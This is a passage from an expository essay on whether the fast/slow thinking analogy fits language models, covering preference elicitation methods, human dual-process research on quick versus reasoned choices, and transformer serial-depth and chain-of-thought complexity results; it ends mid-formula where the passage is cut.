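# Fast and Slow Thinking in Language Models: Whether the Analogy Fits and How It Misleads Preference Evaluation

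## The analogy and the two claims it makes

A language model can answer a question immediately or write out some reasoning first. Researchers often liken these two ways of answering to two kinds of human thinking, which psychologists call System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and automatic, as when people complete the phrase "war and ...", read a billboard, or add 2 and 2. System 2 is slow and effortful, as when they multiply 17 by 24 or check a long argument for mistakes. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West introduced the labels, and Daniel Kahneman made them famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Psychologists still disagree about whether the labels describe two separate systems. The analogy matters for studying what a model prefers because the two ways of answering can produce opposite choices, and the analogy seems to give a reason to trust one over the other.

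### Direct answers, written reasoning and the switch between them

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network, called a forward pass, takes in all the text so far, sends it through a fixed stack of layers, and ends in a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again. If x is the prompt and y is a response of T tokens, the probability of the whole response is

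p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

and producing it takes T forward passes. A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are. At zero the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher values less probable tokens get through more often.

A direct answer is one the model gives without writing any reasoning first. If the answer is a single letter, producing it takes a single forward pass. Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is text the model produces before its answer and can use while answering. In the notation above, a direct answer comes from p(y | x), and an answer after reasoning z comes from p(y | x, z). The network and its weights (the numbers learned in training) can be the same in both cases, with only the input text differing.

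The older way to get written reasoning is to ask for it in the prompt. Many recent models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 family, also have a thinking mode, a setting that makes the model write reasoning before it answers. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) presents thinking and non-thinking modes in one model as a replacement for switching between a chat model and a separate reasoning model. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how the switch works. With thinking on, the model writes its reasoning between two markers and then responds. Turning thinking off puts an empty pair of those markers at the start of the model's turn, so the reasoning section has ended before the model writes anything. Qwen3 models have learned in training to respond directly after an empty section, so the non-thinking mode is also a trained behaviour and doesn't show what the model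 was like before training.

Only some "thinking" models have a switch that turns reasoning on and off in a single set of weights. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) lists Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, along with Qwen3 32B, as models that do. It leaves OLMo 3.1 out of its comparison because the thinking and ordinary versions have separate weights, so a difference between them could come from their training rather than the reasoning.

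The switch is also easy to confuse with an instruction in the prompt. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), a study of models that keep reasoning when the prompt forbids it, separates the two by running the same questions in six modes. Thinking is on in one mode and off in the other five. Of those five, one adds nothing to the prompt. Another adds "Think step by step", which brings the reasoning back in the ordinary answer. Two add prohibitions on reasoning, one stronger than the other. In the last, the researchers write the opening words of the answer and let the model continue.

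Another variable is the reasons request, an instruction to explain or justify a choice. An explanation that comes before the choice is written reasoning and can influence it. If the explanation comes afterward, the request may still influence the choice because it is in the prompt, but the explanation itself can't. The elicitation condition is the full set-up in which a researcher obtains a choice (prompt, answer format, thinking mode and reasons request).

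### How the labels reached language models

The comparison is older than ChatGPT. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) points to a 2019 lecture in which Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, set the goal of moving neural networks from System 1 to System 2. Two papers from 2022 then applied these terms to large language models, but they distinguished the two systems differently.

*ThinkSum* (Ozturkler, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described ordinary prompting as "fast associative thinking", because the model generates or scores each token in one pass and keeps no other intermediate results. One of its examples defines a "binne" as any furry four-legged creature and a "bam" as a simple dwelling, and asks what a binne bam is a place for. Direct prompting gave "people" 55% and "animals" 44%. *ThinkSum* instead had a model list examples of each word, substituted them into the sentence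 (a cat cottage, a rabbit cabin), and averaged the resulting probabilities, which gave "animals" 65%. The averaging was the slow stage, and it took place outside the model. Writing the examples into the prompt, much as a chain of thought would, still left "people" ahead by 51% to 48%. One of the first papers to use this vocabulary therefore treated written reasoning as something System 2 should improve on.

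The version of the analogy that lasted comes from Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski's *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), which they later revised to include GPT-4. They wrote that models are, on the surface, "System 1 thinkers", since each word comes from one automatic pass in one direction. But the model re-reads the question and its own words every time it produces another, so the text can act as an external short-term memory, like a notepad for a person working through a sum. They tested this with trick questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. They also said plainly that they did not mean to equate AI with human cognition, but people repeat that caveat less often than the labels.

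*From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025), a survey of reasoning models, applied the distinction to kinds of model rather than ways of using a model. It classed GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 as System 1, and OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 as System 2. It also adopted the claim from psychology that System 2 is more accurate and more rational than System 1 and corrects its biases.

*System1-Arena* (2026) notes that researchers often use Kahneman's distinction to describe how much a model reasons before answering. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes immediate answers as fast thinking and step-by-step methods as slow thinking, but suggests that the steps may help only because each one makes the correct answer a little more probable, not because they resemble how people learn to solve the problem. Some developers have put the labels into the prompt. The fast mode of *DynamicMind*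 (2025) is a system prompt that tells the model to enter "System 1 Thinking Mode" and asks for a first thought based on "gut feeling". A model trained on many descriptions of gut feelings might respond by imitating one, which is different from answering without reasoning.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) classifies every model that generates text token by token as System 2, and reserves System 1 for systems such as classifiers that turn an input into a decision in one or a few passes. A chatbot that replies "30 days" without showing any reasoning is therefore System 1 for Hagendorff and colleagues but System 2 for Roitman. Roitman presents the mapping only as a "conceptual analogy" for sorting systems by their computational profile. That use is harmless, but problems arise when someone draws conclusions about a model from the label.

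### Asking a model what it prefers

To find out which of two tasks a model prefers, researchers usually give it a forced choice. The model sees both options, such as alphabetizing forty surnames or writing ten metaphors, and has to name one.

A single reply is weak evidence of what a model prefers, partly because models often favour an option because of its position in the list. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated this position bias in four small models, with zero meaning no bias. When the models had to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew about threefold or more in three of them and changed direction in Qwen 3 8B, from 0.305 to −1.141. Researchers therefore ask each question in both orders. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran ten trials with the options in one order and ten with them swapped, then pooled the twenty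 into a win rate, the share of trials in which the model chose a given option over the other.

Suppose the metaphors win nine times out of ten when they come first and seven times out of ten when they come second. Their win rate is 16/20, or 0.80. If the model always picked the first option, the metaphors would win all ten trials in one order and none in the other. Their win rate would be 0.50, which looks just like indifference unless someone checks the two orders separately. Repeating the question also helps only if the replies can vary. Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, where ten repeats of one prompt should mostly agree, so their twenty trials carry less information than twenty independent draws would. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) varied more of the set-up, using four wordings of each question,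 both orders, and random labels for the options. *Social Priors* (2026) reads the probabilities of the letters A and B directly from the first token of the response. That works only if the letter comes first, so the method can measure only direct answers.

To rank many options at once, researchers commonly fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at

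P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Equal scores give 0.50, and the further apart the scores, the closer the probability is to 0 or 1.

Forcing a choice produces an answer even when the model favors neither option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare values in the abstract and let them reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The models gave one of those two replies in 48.2% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model.

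Three terms need fixing here, since papers use them differently. A disposition is a stable tendency to choose in a certain way under stated conditions. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, define a model's preferences as dispositions of this sort, which lets them set aside whether the model feels anything. A stated preference is what a model says it would choose when nothing follows from the answer. A revealed preference is what its choices show, and in the strict sense the model must carry out what it chooses. Wang and colleagues had models name a task on the first line and then do it. (With long professional tasks they cut the response off at 300 tokens to save money, but the models had no warning of that.)

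Others use "revealed" more loosely. Mahajan and colleagues apply it to choices in detailed written dilemmas, where the model only decides what it would do. Wang and colleagues object to calling a hypothetical choice revealed. Their objection is reasonable, because a model that chooses the task of sorting the forty surnames in a story never has to do it.

### The claim about kind and the claim about evidence

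In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a researcher runs the surnames-or-metaphors question on one model with its thinking mode off and then on. The model chooses the metaphors in 16 of 20 trials with thinking off, and in 7 of 20 with thinking on. The weights, the tasks and the wording of the question are the same in both conditions, and the researcher has to report which task the model prefers.

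Anyone who applies the System 1 and System 2 analogy here relies on two claims. The claim about kind is that direct answers and reasoned answers come from two different processes, as intuition and deliberation supposedly do in people. The claim about evidence is that one of the two conditions shows the model's real preference. "Real" is vague, but in at least one testable sense it means that the choices in that condition better predict how the model will act.

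Neither claim implies the other. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* objects to the first because the written steps come from the same generator as the answers, and *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats deliberation as a learned habit of producing long chains of thought, with no separate System 2 behind it. Even if both papers are right, a single process might give a more reliable reading after a thousand tokens than after one, or a less reliable one. If they are wrong and the processes do differ in kind, both could still be poor guides to what the model will do once deployed.

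The claim about evidence gets much of its appeal from questions that have right answers. Hagendorff and colleagues asked models when a cave was half full, given that its bat colony doubles every day and fills the cave in 60 days. GPT-3-davinci-003, one of the larger models from before ChatGPT, replied "30 days". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out some algebra and arrived at 59. Anyone can check that 59 is correct and see which style of answering did better. The questions about surnames and metaphors have no answer key, so it takes a further argument to show that the reasoned choice is better or worse, and people have argued for both.

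In one version, the quick answer shows the model's real preference. This draws on psychology, where people often give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. Roitman recounts early work by Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans on a logic puzzle, in which an automatic process drove people's choices and they often made up their explanations afterwards. Applied to models, the idea is that written reasoning either makes the initial preference sound better or replaces it with a more presentable one. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* raises a narrower suspicion of this kind, suggesting that written reasoning may rationalise a position bias. If the quick answer does show the real preference, the model likes metaphors, and 0.80 is the number to report.

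In the opposite version, the considered answer is authentic. A person's snap choice may depend on which option came first or sounded nicer, and people generally treat the choice that survives reflection as the person's real preference. Ajayi and colleagues provide evidence that could support this view. They reason that a model which genuinely prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, and they found that thinking made choices more coherent by this test in all three sizes of GPT-5.4 that they tried. They don't conclude that the reasoned choices are the authentic ones, and coherence alone wouldn't establish it, since a model could feign preferences consistently. If the considered answer is the authentic one, the model leans towards sorting surnames, and the number to report is 0.35.

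Both versions assume that a model has one preference, which the right condition would reveal. Chawla and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. Across seven models and four sets of questions, they found cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) that a single ranking with random noise could rarely explain. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. They use "preferences" only in an "as if" sense, to mean a description that fits the behaviour.

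The two versions also lead to opposite experiments. A researcher who thinks quick answers are candid will turn thinking off and forbid explanations, while one who trusts considered answers will turn thinking on and leave room for reflection. Each may then publish a finding that the other's set-up would have reversed. A record of behaviour could settle the disagreement. A researcher could give the model a queue of office jobs, let it choose which to do next and then do it, and count how often it picks the one with the surnames.

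## What the human evidence says about quick and considered preferences

Psychologists have argued about people's quick and considered answers since the 1970s, under the name dual-process theory. Most of that work uses problems with right answers. Social psychologists used different experiments to study whether the quick or the considered answer better predicts what someone will do.

### What dual-process theory claims

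The usual reference is Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). It was the second-most cited paper published that year in a Sage journal, according to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual-Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024). By the time they wrote it, Evans and Stanovich had both stopped using the labels System 1 and System 2 because these suggest exactly two systems in the brain. They use the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processing instead, and allow that each type may involve many systems.

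A Type 1 process is autonomous, meaning that it runs whenever its trigger appears. It needs almost no working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they use it. Examples include recognising a face and applying a rule that has been practised until it became automatic. A Type 2 process needs working memory. It also involves what Evans and Stanovich call cognitive decoupling, keeping an imagined situation apart from what one believes to be true. Someone considering a job in another city does this when she pictures living there.

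Those are the defining features, and the others usually listed are only correlates. Type 1 processing tends to be fast, nonconscious and associative, and Type 2 processing tends to be slow, conscious and rule-based, but neither has to be. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to infer Type 1 processing from speed alone, or to believe that Type 1 processing causes all errors and Type 2 processing is always right. Quick responses do well where experience has taught people useful cues, and badly where someone has arranged the cues to exploit people, as supermarkets do with their floor space. So the claim that System 2 is more accurate and rational, which the survey by Li and colleagues carried over to reasoning models, holds in people only under certain conditions.

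They also distinguish types of processing from modes. A person can do Type 2 reasoning carefully, casually or anywhere in between, and these degrees are modes of one type. A difference in the amount of thinking therefore doesn't by itself show a difference in type.

On their account the two types interact in a particular order. Type 1 processing supplies a default response, and Type 2 processing may or may not step in to replace it. Their best evidence comes from experiments that set logic against belief. People read an argument and say whether its conclusion follows:

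- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, yet 71% of participants accepted it. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form which concluded that some millionaires are not rich. When researchers hurried people or gave them something to memorise at the same time, logical accuracy fell and belief influenced their answers more. If these conditions had only made the task harder, people would have guessed more, and both logic and belief would have had less influence. Evans and Stanovich add that the two kinds of response are associated with activity in different brain regions, and that more intelligent people tend to be better at resisting the believable conclusion, at least when the instructions ask for logic.

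### What the critics dispute

In *Two Is Not Always Better Than One* (2009), Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul doubted that the features used to separate the two systems occur together. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer made the same criticism in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles* (2011). They pointed out that six either/or features give 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and that a strict two-system theory allows only two of them. Evans and Stanovich replied that no theorist had ever claimed the features always occur together, and that one feature is enough to separate the systems.

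In *The Insidious Number Two*, Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) argued that nobody has shown that consciousness, efficiency, intentionality and controllability correlate at all. Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, had answered that current theories don't need such correlations, but Melnikoff and Bargh quoted papers by members of that group that still listed the features together ("fast, autonomous, and high capacity"). They added that a theory whose one defining feature correlates with nothing can't predict anything.

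That last point goes too far, because a theory that defines Type 2 processing by its use of working memory does predict that a memory load will suppress some responses and spare others. But the quotations are still damaging, because they show how easily even careful authors assume that a process with one feature has the rest. The analogy with language models depends on the same assumption. People see that a direct answer is quick and suppose that it is also intuitive, biased or candid, which the careful version of the theory does not support.

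Kruglanski and Gigerenzer make the larger claim that there is only one process. They argue that intuitive and deliberate judgments both follow rules, and that the same rules can underlie both. A shopper might follow "buy the brand you recognise" in half a second or after a minute's thought. Evans and Stanovich answer that almost anything a brain or a computer does can be described as following rules, so the description can't show whether there are one or two mechanisms. This seems right, though it leaves their own position less distinct than they would like. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary published alongside their article, observes that a default which further thought may override looks much like the single-process model they reject.

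The most recent challenge, *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (De Neys, 2023), disputes the assumption that intuition cannot produce certain responses, which De Neys calls exclusivity. In one of his examples, a small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and a large tray holds 100, nine of them red. Drawing a red marble wins a prize. Many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the small one gives a better chance of winning (10% against 9%). On the traditional account, everyone feels drawn to the large tray, and those who choose the small one have stopped to think and corrected themselves.

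The two-response method tests this directly. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, under a tight deadline or while memorising something, then see the problem again and take as long as they like. Most participants whose final answer is correct had already given it the first time. De Neys reports the same pattern for moral dilemmas and for choices between keeping and sharing money. Preventing deliberation has a modest effect. In one of the largest studies of reasoning biases, it lowered accuracy from 62% to 52%, and in a meta-analysis of cooperation experiments, the shift was about 3%.

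De Neys concedes that nobody can be sure a hurried participant didn't deliberate a little, since no theory says how many seconds deliberation takes. He therefore adds a conceptual argument. Suppose people switch to deliberation when their intuition conflicts with the deliberate answer. To notice the conflict they would need to have the deliberate answer already, and then they would have no reason to switch. His way out is to let intuition supply both of the competing responses. If their strengths are I₁ and I₂, each between 0 and 1, the person's uncertainty is

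U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

and deliberation begins when U passes some threshold. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.2, U is 0.3 and the stronger response probably wins without further thought. With strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, U is 0.9 and the person stops to think. De Neys presents the formula as a first sketch. *The dual-system approach is a useful heuristic*, one of the published commentaries, objects that even this framework constrains models of thinking unnecessarily and raises problems of falsifiability.

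If something like his sketch is correct, a considered preference may have been present from the start. A person who likes the quick answer at first and the other one on reflection may have been inclined towards both, and deliberation decided between them. De Neys does find one reliable difference between the two stages. People who answered correctly at once often struggled to explain why and did so much better after deliberating, so deliberation may improve people's explanations more than their answers.

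The theory has survived these criticisms, and Güss and Powell (2026) still count it among the most influential in cognitive psychology. But its defenders now support a narrower version than the one language-model researchers borrowed. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* describes one narrow version, in which System 2 is System 1 reasoning aided by working memory. Hagendorff and colleagues had a similar idea in mind when they compared a model's written reasoning to a notepad.

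### What happens when people explain their tastes

The best-known evidence for quick preferences comes from a jam tasting. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students taste and rate five strawberry jams that trained tasters for *Consumer Reports* had ranked from best to nearly worst. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. The others, the control group, wrote about why they had chosen their degree subject, so the groups differed only in the topic they wrote about. The control group's ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The average was 0.11 among the students who had explained their tastes.

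In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching page on the jam study, gives the researchers' explanation that people who look for reasons focus on features that stand out but matter little. For example, lumpiness is easy to describe, so a taster who has written that a jam is lumpy may give this more weight than she did while tasting it.

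The study shows that asking people for reasons can change the preference they report, so the request is itself an experimental treatment and not a neutral way of finding out more. The study is often cited as proof that first impressions are truer, but it measured preferences against experts' opinions, and a student who enjoys the jam the experts ranked last isn't making a mistake.

Other experiments by Wilson's group tested how well people's ratings predicted their behaviour. In *Effects of Analyzing Reasons on Attitude–Behavior Consistency* (1984), Wilson, Dunn and colleagues had people rate some puzzles and then let them play freely. The ratings were worse at predicting which puzzles people played with if they had first explained why they felt as they did. In another experiment, some people in dating couples listed reasons why their relationship was going the way it was and then rated it,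 while others only rated it. The correlation between the rating and whether the couple was still together several months later was about 0.6 for those who only gave a rating and about 0.1 for those who listed reasons first.

This is the closest human parallel to the question about models, and it favours the answer given without reasons. That may be because the people in these experiments went on to act without anyone asking them for reasons. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) allowed that attitudes formed by analysing reasons might be better informed and less impulsive, but argued that they can still do harm. They let students choose a poster to take home, either a reproduction of a painting or a humorous one. Students who had analysed their reasons were more likely to take a humorous poster, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice than control students were. Their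 reasoned preference predicted which poster they took, but was a poor predictor of how they would later feel about it.

*The Disruptive Effects of Explaining Attitudes* (Wilson, Kraft and Dunn, 1989) found that the effect occurred mainly in people who knew little about the subject. *Effects of Affective and Cognitive Focus on the Attitude–Behavior Relation* (Millar and Tesser, 1986) helps explain why it occurs. Participants thought about either how some puzzles made them feel or why they felt that way, and then rated the puzzles. Some could then play freely, while others expected a test of analytic ability and so had a practical reason to choose one puzzle over another. Ratings made after thinking about feelings predicted behaviour better in free play, and ratings made after thinking about reasons predicted it better when people were preparing for the test. This evidence suggests that neither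 kind of reflection is the better predictor in general, and that a stated preference best predicts an action when the same considerations influence both.

Later studies have supported the narrow finding about analysing reasons better than the broad claim that thinking spoils choices. In *Effects of Reasons Analysis on the Accuracy of Predicting Basketball Games* (1999), Jamin Halberstadt and Gary Levine asked basketball fans to predict tournament results, and those who analysed their reasons did worse. The bolder claim that people choose better among complex options when distracted from thinking about them became popular in the 2000s. Nieuwenstein and colleagues tested it with 399 participants in *On Making the Right Choice* (2015) and found no such advantage. Their meta-analysis of earlier studies didn't support the claim either.

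### How well quick associations predict behaviour

Research on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) also bears on the idea that quick responses reveal what considered ones conceal. The test measures associations by timing how long people take to sort items. In one version, people sort faces and words with two keys. The same key is used for Black faces and unpleasant words in one part of the test, and for white faces and unpleasant words in another. Faster sorting in one part counts as a stronger association between the categories that share a key. Many people came to see the score as a measure of prejudice that respondents hide or don't know they have.

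Three meta-analyses have asked how well such scores predict behaviour, compared with simply asking people what they think.

| Meta-analysis | What it covered | Quick test | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald and colleagues (2009) | 122 reports on many topics, including consumer and political choices | r = 0.27 | r = 0.36 |
| Oswald and colleagues (2013) | Racial and ethnic discrimination | r of about 0.14 | no worse than the quick test |
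| Kurdi and colleagues (2019) | 217 reports on behaviour between social groups, 36,071 people | β = 0.14 | β = 0.11 |

The r values are correlations. The β values show how much each measure adds after accounting for the other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in behaviour that the scores account for, which is about 7% for a correlation of 0.27 and 13% for 0.36.

Across all topics, self-reports predicted behaviour better than the timed IAT did. Greenwald and colleagues found that self-reports lost much of their predictive power on socially sensitive topics, and that the IAT better predicted behaviour between Black and white Americans. That would fit the idea that quick responses are candid when people have something to hide. Oswald and colleagues re-examined this area with a different selection of studies and found that the IAT predicted behaviour no better than simple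 questions. Kurdi and colleagues found that each measure slightly improved on predictions made with the other alone. In the 13 studies that matched the test closely to the behaviour and met several other methodological standards, the correlation between the IAT and behaviour rose to 0.37.

Quick associations may still matter despite the small correlation, since the test is noisy and a person's score can change from one sitting to the next. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (2019), by Forscher and colleagues, offers stronger evidence against their importance. It covers 492 studies with 87,418 participants. If quick associations were the underlying cause of behaviour, changing them should change behaviour too. Many of the procedures did change people's scores, at least briefly, but the changes in scores didn't account for any changes in behaviour.

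### Whether conduct or judgement shows what someone values

Measurements like these can't settle which attitude to call a person's real one. Philosophers disagree about that even when they agree on what the person says and does.

Tamar Gendler, in *Alief and Belief* (2008), describes visitors on a glass walkway above the Grand Canyon who tremble even though they have walked out onto it and would readily say it is safe. Gendler thinks they do believe it is safe. The trembling comes from a different state, which she calls alief, an automatic, associative bundle of an image, a feeling and an impulse to act. Unlike belief, which responds to evidence, alief responds to habit and appearance. On her view, someone's considered judgement can be a good guide to what they believe even when their alief better predicts how they will behave.

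Eric Schwitzgebel rejects this division in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2010). His example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who has studied the evidence and sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is surprised when a Black student makes a clever remark in class, and she needs more evidence to be convinced that he is bright. Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a whole pattern of dispositions, including what one says, feels and expects. Juliet has only part of the pattern, so there is no yes-or-no answer to whether she really believes that all races are equally intelligent, and the accurate description is of how she responds in which circumstances.

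Gendler can reply that this loses a distinction worth keeping, because Juliet would change her mind if the evidence changed, whereas her surprise would persist for some time either way. But if aliefs govern much of everyday conduct, then knowing what someone believes, in Gendler's sense, is less useful for predicting what they will do. Schwitzgebel's list of dispositions is more useful for that, although he declines to call any one of them the belief.

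When values are involved, people can favor what someone does over what that person thinks is right on reflection. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery though he is convinced that he ought to turn him in. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck acts well for good reasons, since he responds to Jim's humanity though he can't put this into words. Most readers agree with her that Huck's conduct shows him at his best, but the same readers may well say that Juliet's considered view reflects who she really is.

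An experiment by Newman, Bloom and Knobe in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) suggests why. Participants read about a man whose religious convictions condemned homosexuality but who was attracted to other men. Liberals tended to see his true self in the attraction, and conservatives were less inclined to. People seem to treat the side of a person they approve of as the real one. A researcher deciding which of two conditions shows a model's true preference faces the same temptation, particularly when one condition gives a more agreeable result.

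### What the theory permits

Dual-process theory comes closest to endorsing considered preferences in Stanovich's three-level model of the mind, which Evans and Stanovich describe in their article. The autonomous mind contains the Type 1 processes, which pursue narrow, built-in or learned goals. The algorithmic mind can hold those processes back and run simulations. The reflective mind decides when the algorithmic mind should do this, and it contains the person's high-level goals and standards of evidence. A reader could conclude that the reflective level holds what the person really wants.

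Evans and Stanovich don't draw that conclusion, and two of their points count against it. They insist that rationality belongs to the whole person and that calling a process inside the person rational is a mistake. The same applies to preferences, since it is the person who prefers one jam to another. They also point out that people can use Type 2 processing to defend a choice it did not produce, as they did in Wason and Evans's logic puzzle. In the four-card version, people choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. Most choose the A, or the A and the 3, apparently because the rule mentions them. Only about 10% choose the correct pair, the A and the 7. Evans and Stanovich know of no one who chose wrongly and reported simply matching the cards to the words in the rule.

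The theory doesn't support the idea that quick responses are authentic either. A default is the response a person gives when nothing intervenes, and whether anything intervenes depends on time, motivation, practice and what else the person is trying to do. So the theory suggests that anyone forecasting behaviour should find out how much thinking the later situation allows and encourages. The student's first rating probably better predicts which jar she will grab on her way to the till, while her reasoned rating probably better predicts which jam she will recommend when a friend asks her to explain.

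## One network run for more or fewer steps

Anyone who has a language model's weights can list every step it computes between a question and an answer, which nobody can do for a person's brain between tasting a jam and rating it. The claim that direct and reasoned answers come from two different kinds of process can therefore be checked by examining those steps.

### How writing a token adds depth

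Suppose a model with 40 layers gets the question about surnames and metaphors. The network starts with a vector, or list of numbers, for each token of the prompt. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's output, partly through attention, which lets each position gather information from earlier positions. After layer 40, the vector at the last position determines the probabilities for the next token. The software picks "B" as the model's direct answer.

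A reasoned answer begins the same way, except that the first token is a word such as "Okay". The same 40 layers, with the same weights, run again for each new token until the software picks the answer after about 500 tokens. The last pass is a direct answer to a longer prompt that includes the reasoning.

What does change is the serial depth, the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Count each layer as one step, and write d(i, ℓ) for the depth behind the result of layer ℓ at position i. Then

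d(i, ℓ) = 1 + max d(j, ℓ − 1), taken over all positions j up to i

The tokens of the prompt are there from the start, so their depth is 0, and layer 40 has depth 40 at every position. A generated token isn't there from the start. The software can pick it only when layer 40 has finished at the previous position, so

d(i + 1, 0) = d(i, 40)

One token therefore takes 40 dependent steps, two take 80, and 500 take up to 500 × 40 = 20,000.

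Attention can't add this depth by itself. The software stores the activations from earlier positions, and the network uses them at every later one, but layer 12 can use only what layer 11 produced, which is the result of just 11 steps. It can't use the results of layer 40, even from positions that the network finished long ago. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that for a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, written reasoning is the only way to get information from later layers back to earlier ones. A prompt of 10,000 tokens makes the computation wider, since more positions take part, but the first token of the reply still comes after 40 steps. The same is true if someone pastes a finished 500-token solution into the prompt, because whoever wrote the solution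 has already done the serial work.

The figure of 20,000 is a maximum, reached only if every token depends on the one before, and much of what models write is filler. Each token also carries little information back to layer 1, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. The stored activations hold far more, but they lie at fixed depths.

Counting layers is rough too, because a single layer does many things in sequence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues break the forward pass down into elementary operations, such as adding two numbers, and work out an upper bound on the longest chain. For Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, the bound for a text of T tokens is

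11,322 + 20 · log₂ T

At the model's maximum length, the bound is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 to the bound, while feeding back one more token can add more than 11,000.

All this holds for ordinary transformers, but other designs may do long serial computation without writing any reasoning, so a quick reply with no visible reasoning is not necessarily a sign of shallow computation. Some designs feed a vector back to the first layer instead of a token. DiffusionGemma drafts text and revises it over up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts its serial depth at up to 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if the drafts count as hidden computation, and at 1.1 times if people can read the drafts like written reasoning. In practice the model stops after 12 to 16 rounds, so the larger figure overstates ordinary use by a factor of about three.

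### What the extra steps make possible

Complexity theorists have worked out what transformers could compute, at best, with more or fewer of these steps. They treat the network as a device that reads n symbols and answers yes or no, and they let n grow while the number of layers stays fixed. The central results are in Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023).

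| Tokens written before answering | What a transformer can decide | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, if they may be wide and may take majority votes |
| About log n | At most L | Problems that need very little memory; Merrill and Sabharwal know of none where so few steps help |
| About n | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive ones | Enough to follow any machine with a fixed number of states through its inputs |
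| Any fixed power of n | Exactly P | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a later survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), tightens the bound for log n steps to TC⁰, so a very short piece of reasoning may add no expressive power.

The positive results in the table rely on a construction that uses the written text as a computer's memory. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols along a tape, one cell at a time. For each step of the machine, the transformer writes one token that records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the current symbol, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was at that cell, and looks up what it wrote there.

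Attention produces averages rather than sums, so at step i it gives cell number q as q/i. Because the divisor changes from step to step, these values can't be used directly to match cells. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore rescale the vector (q/i, 1/i, −q/i, −1/i) to length 1, which removes i. Two rescaled vectors have an inner product of 1 only if their cell numbers are equal.

The results in the table rest on several assumptions. The numbers inside the network have a precision that grows with the logarithm of the text length, which is just enough to track positions. The upper limits assume little else. The construction also needs attention that divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, layers in which no position attends to itself, and a slightly generalised form of normalisation. Real models use softmax attention, which spreads some weight over every position. Kolaitis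 and Sengupta list a 2026 proof that softmax transformers can also simulate any Turing machine if their output length is unlimited, so the general picture probably doesn't depend on the idealised attention. The claim that n steps add power assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. Every result is about what some setting of the weights could do, and training may not find that setting.

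The theory also has something to say about where fast thinking would end and slow thinking begin. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, write CoT(r(n)) for the problems a transformer can solve in about r(n) written steps. They prove that for any reasonable r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0,

CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

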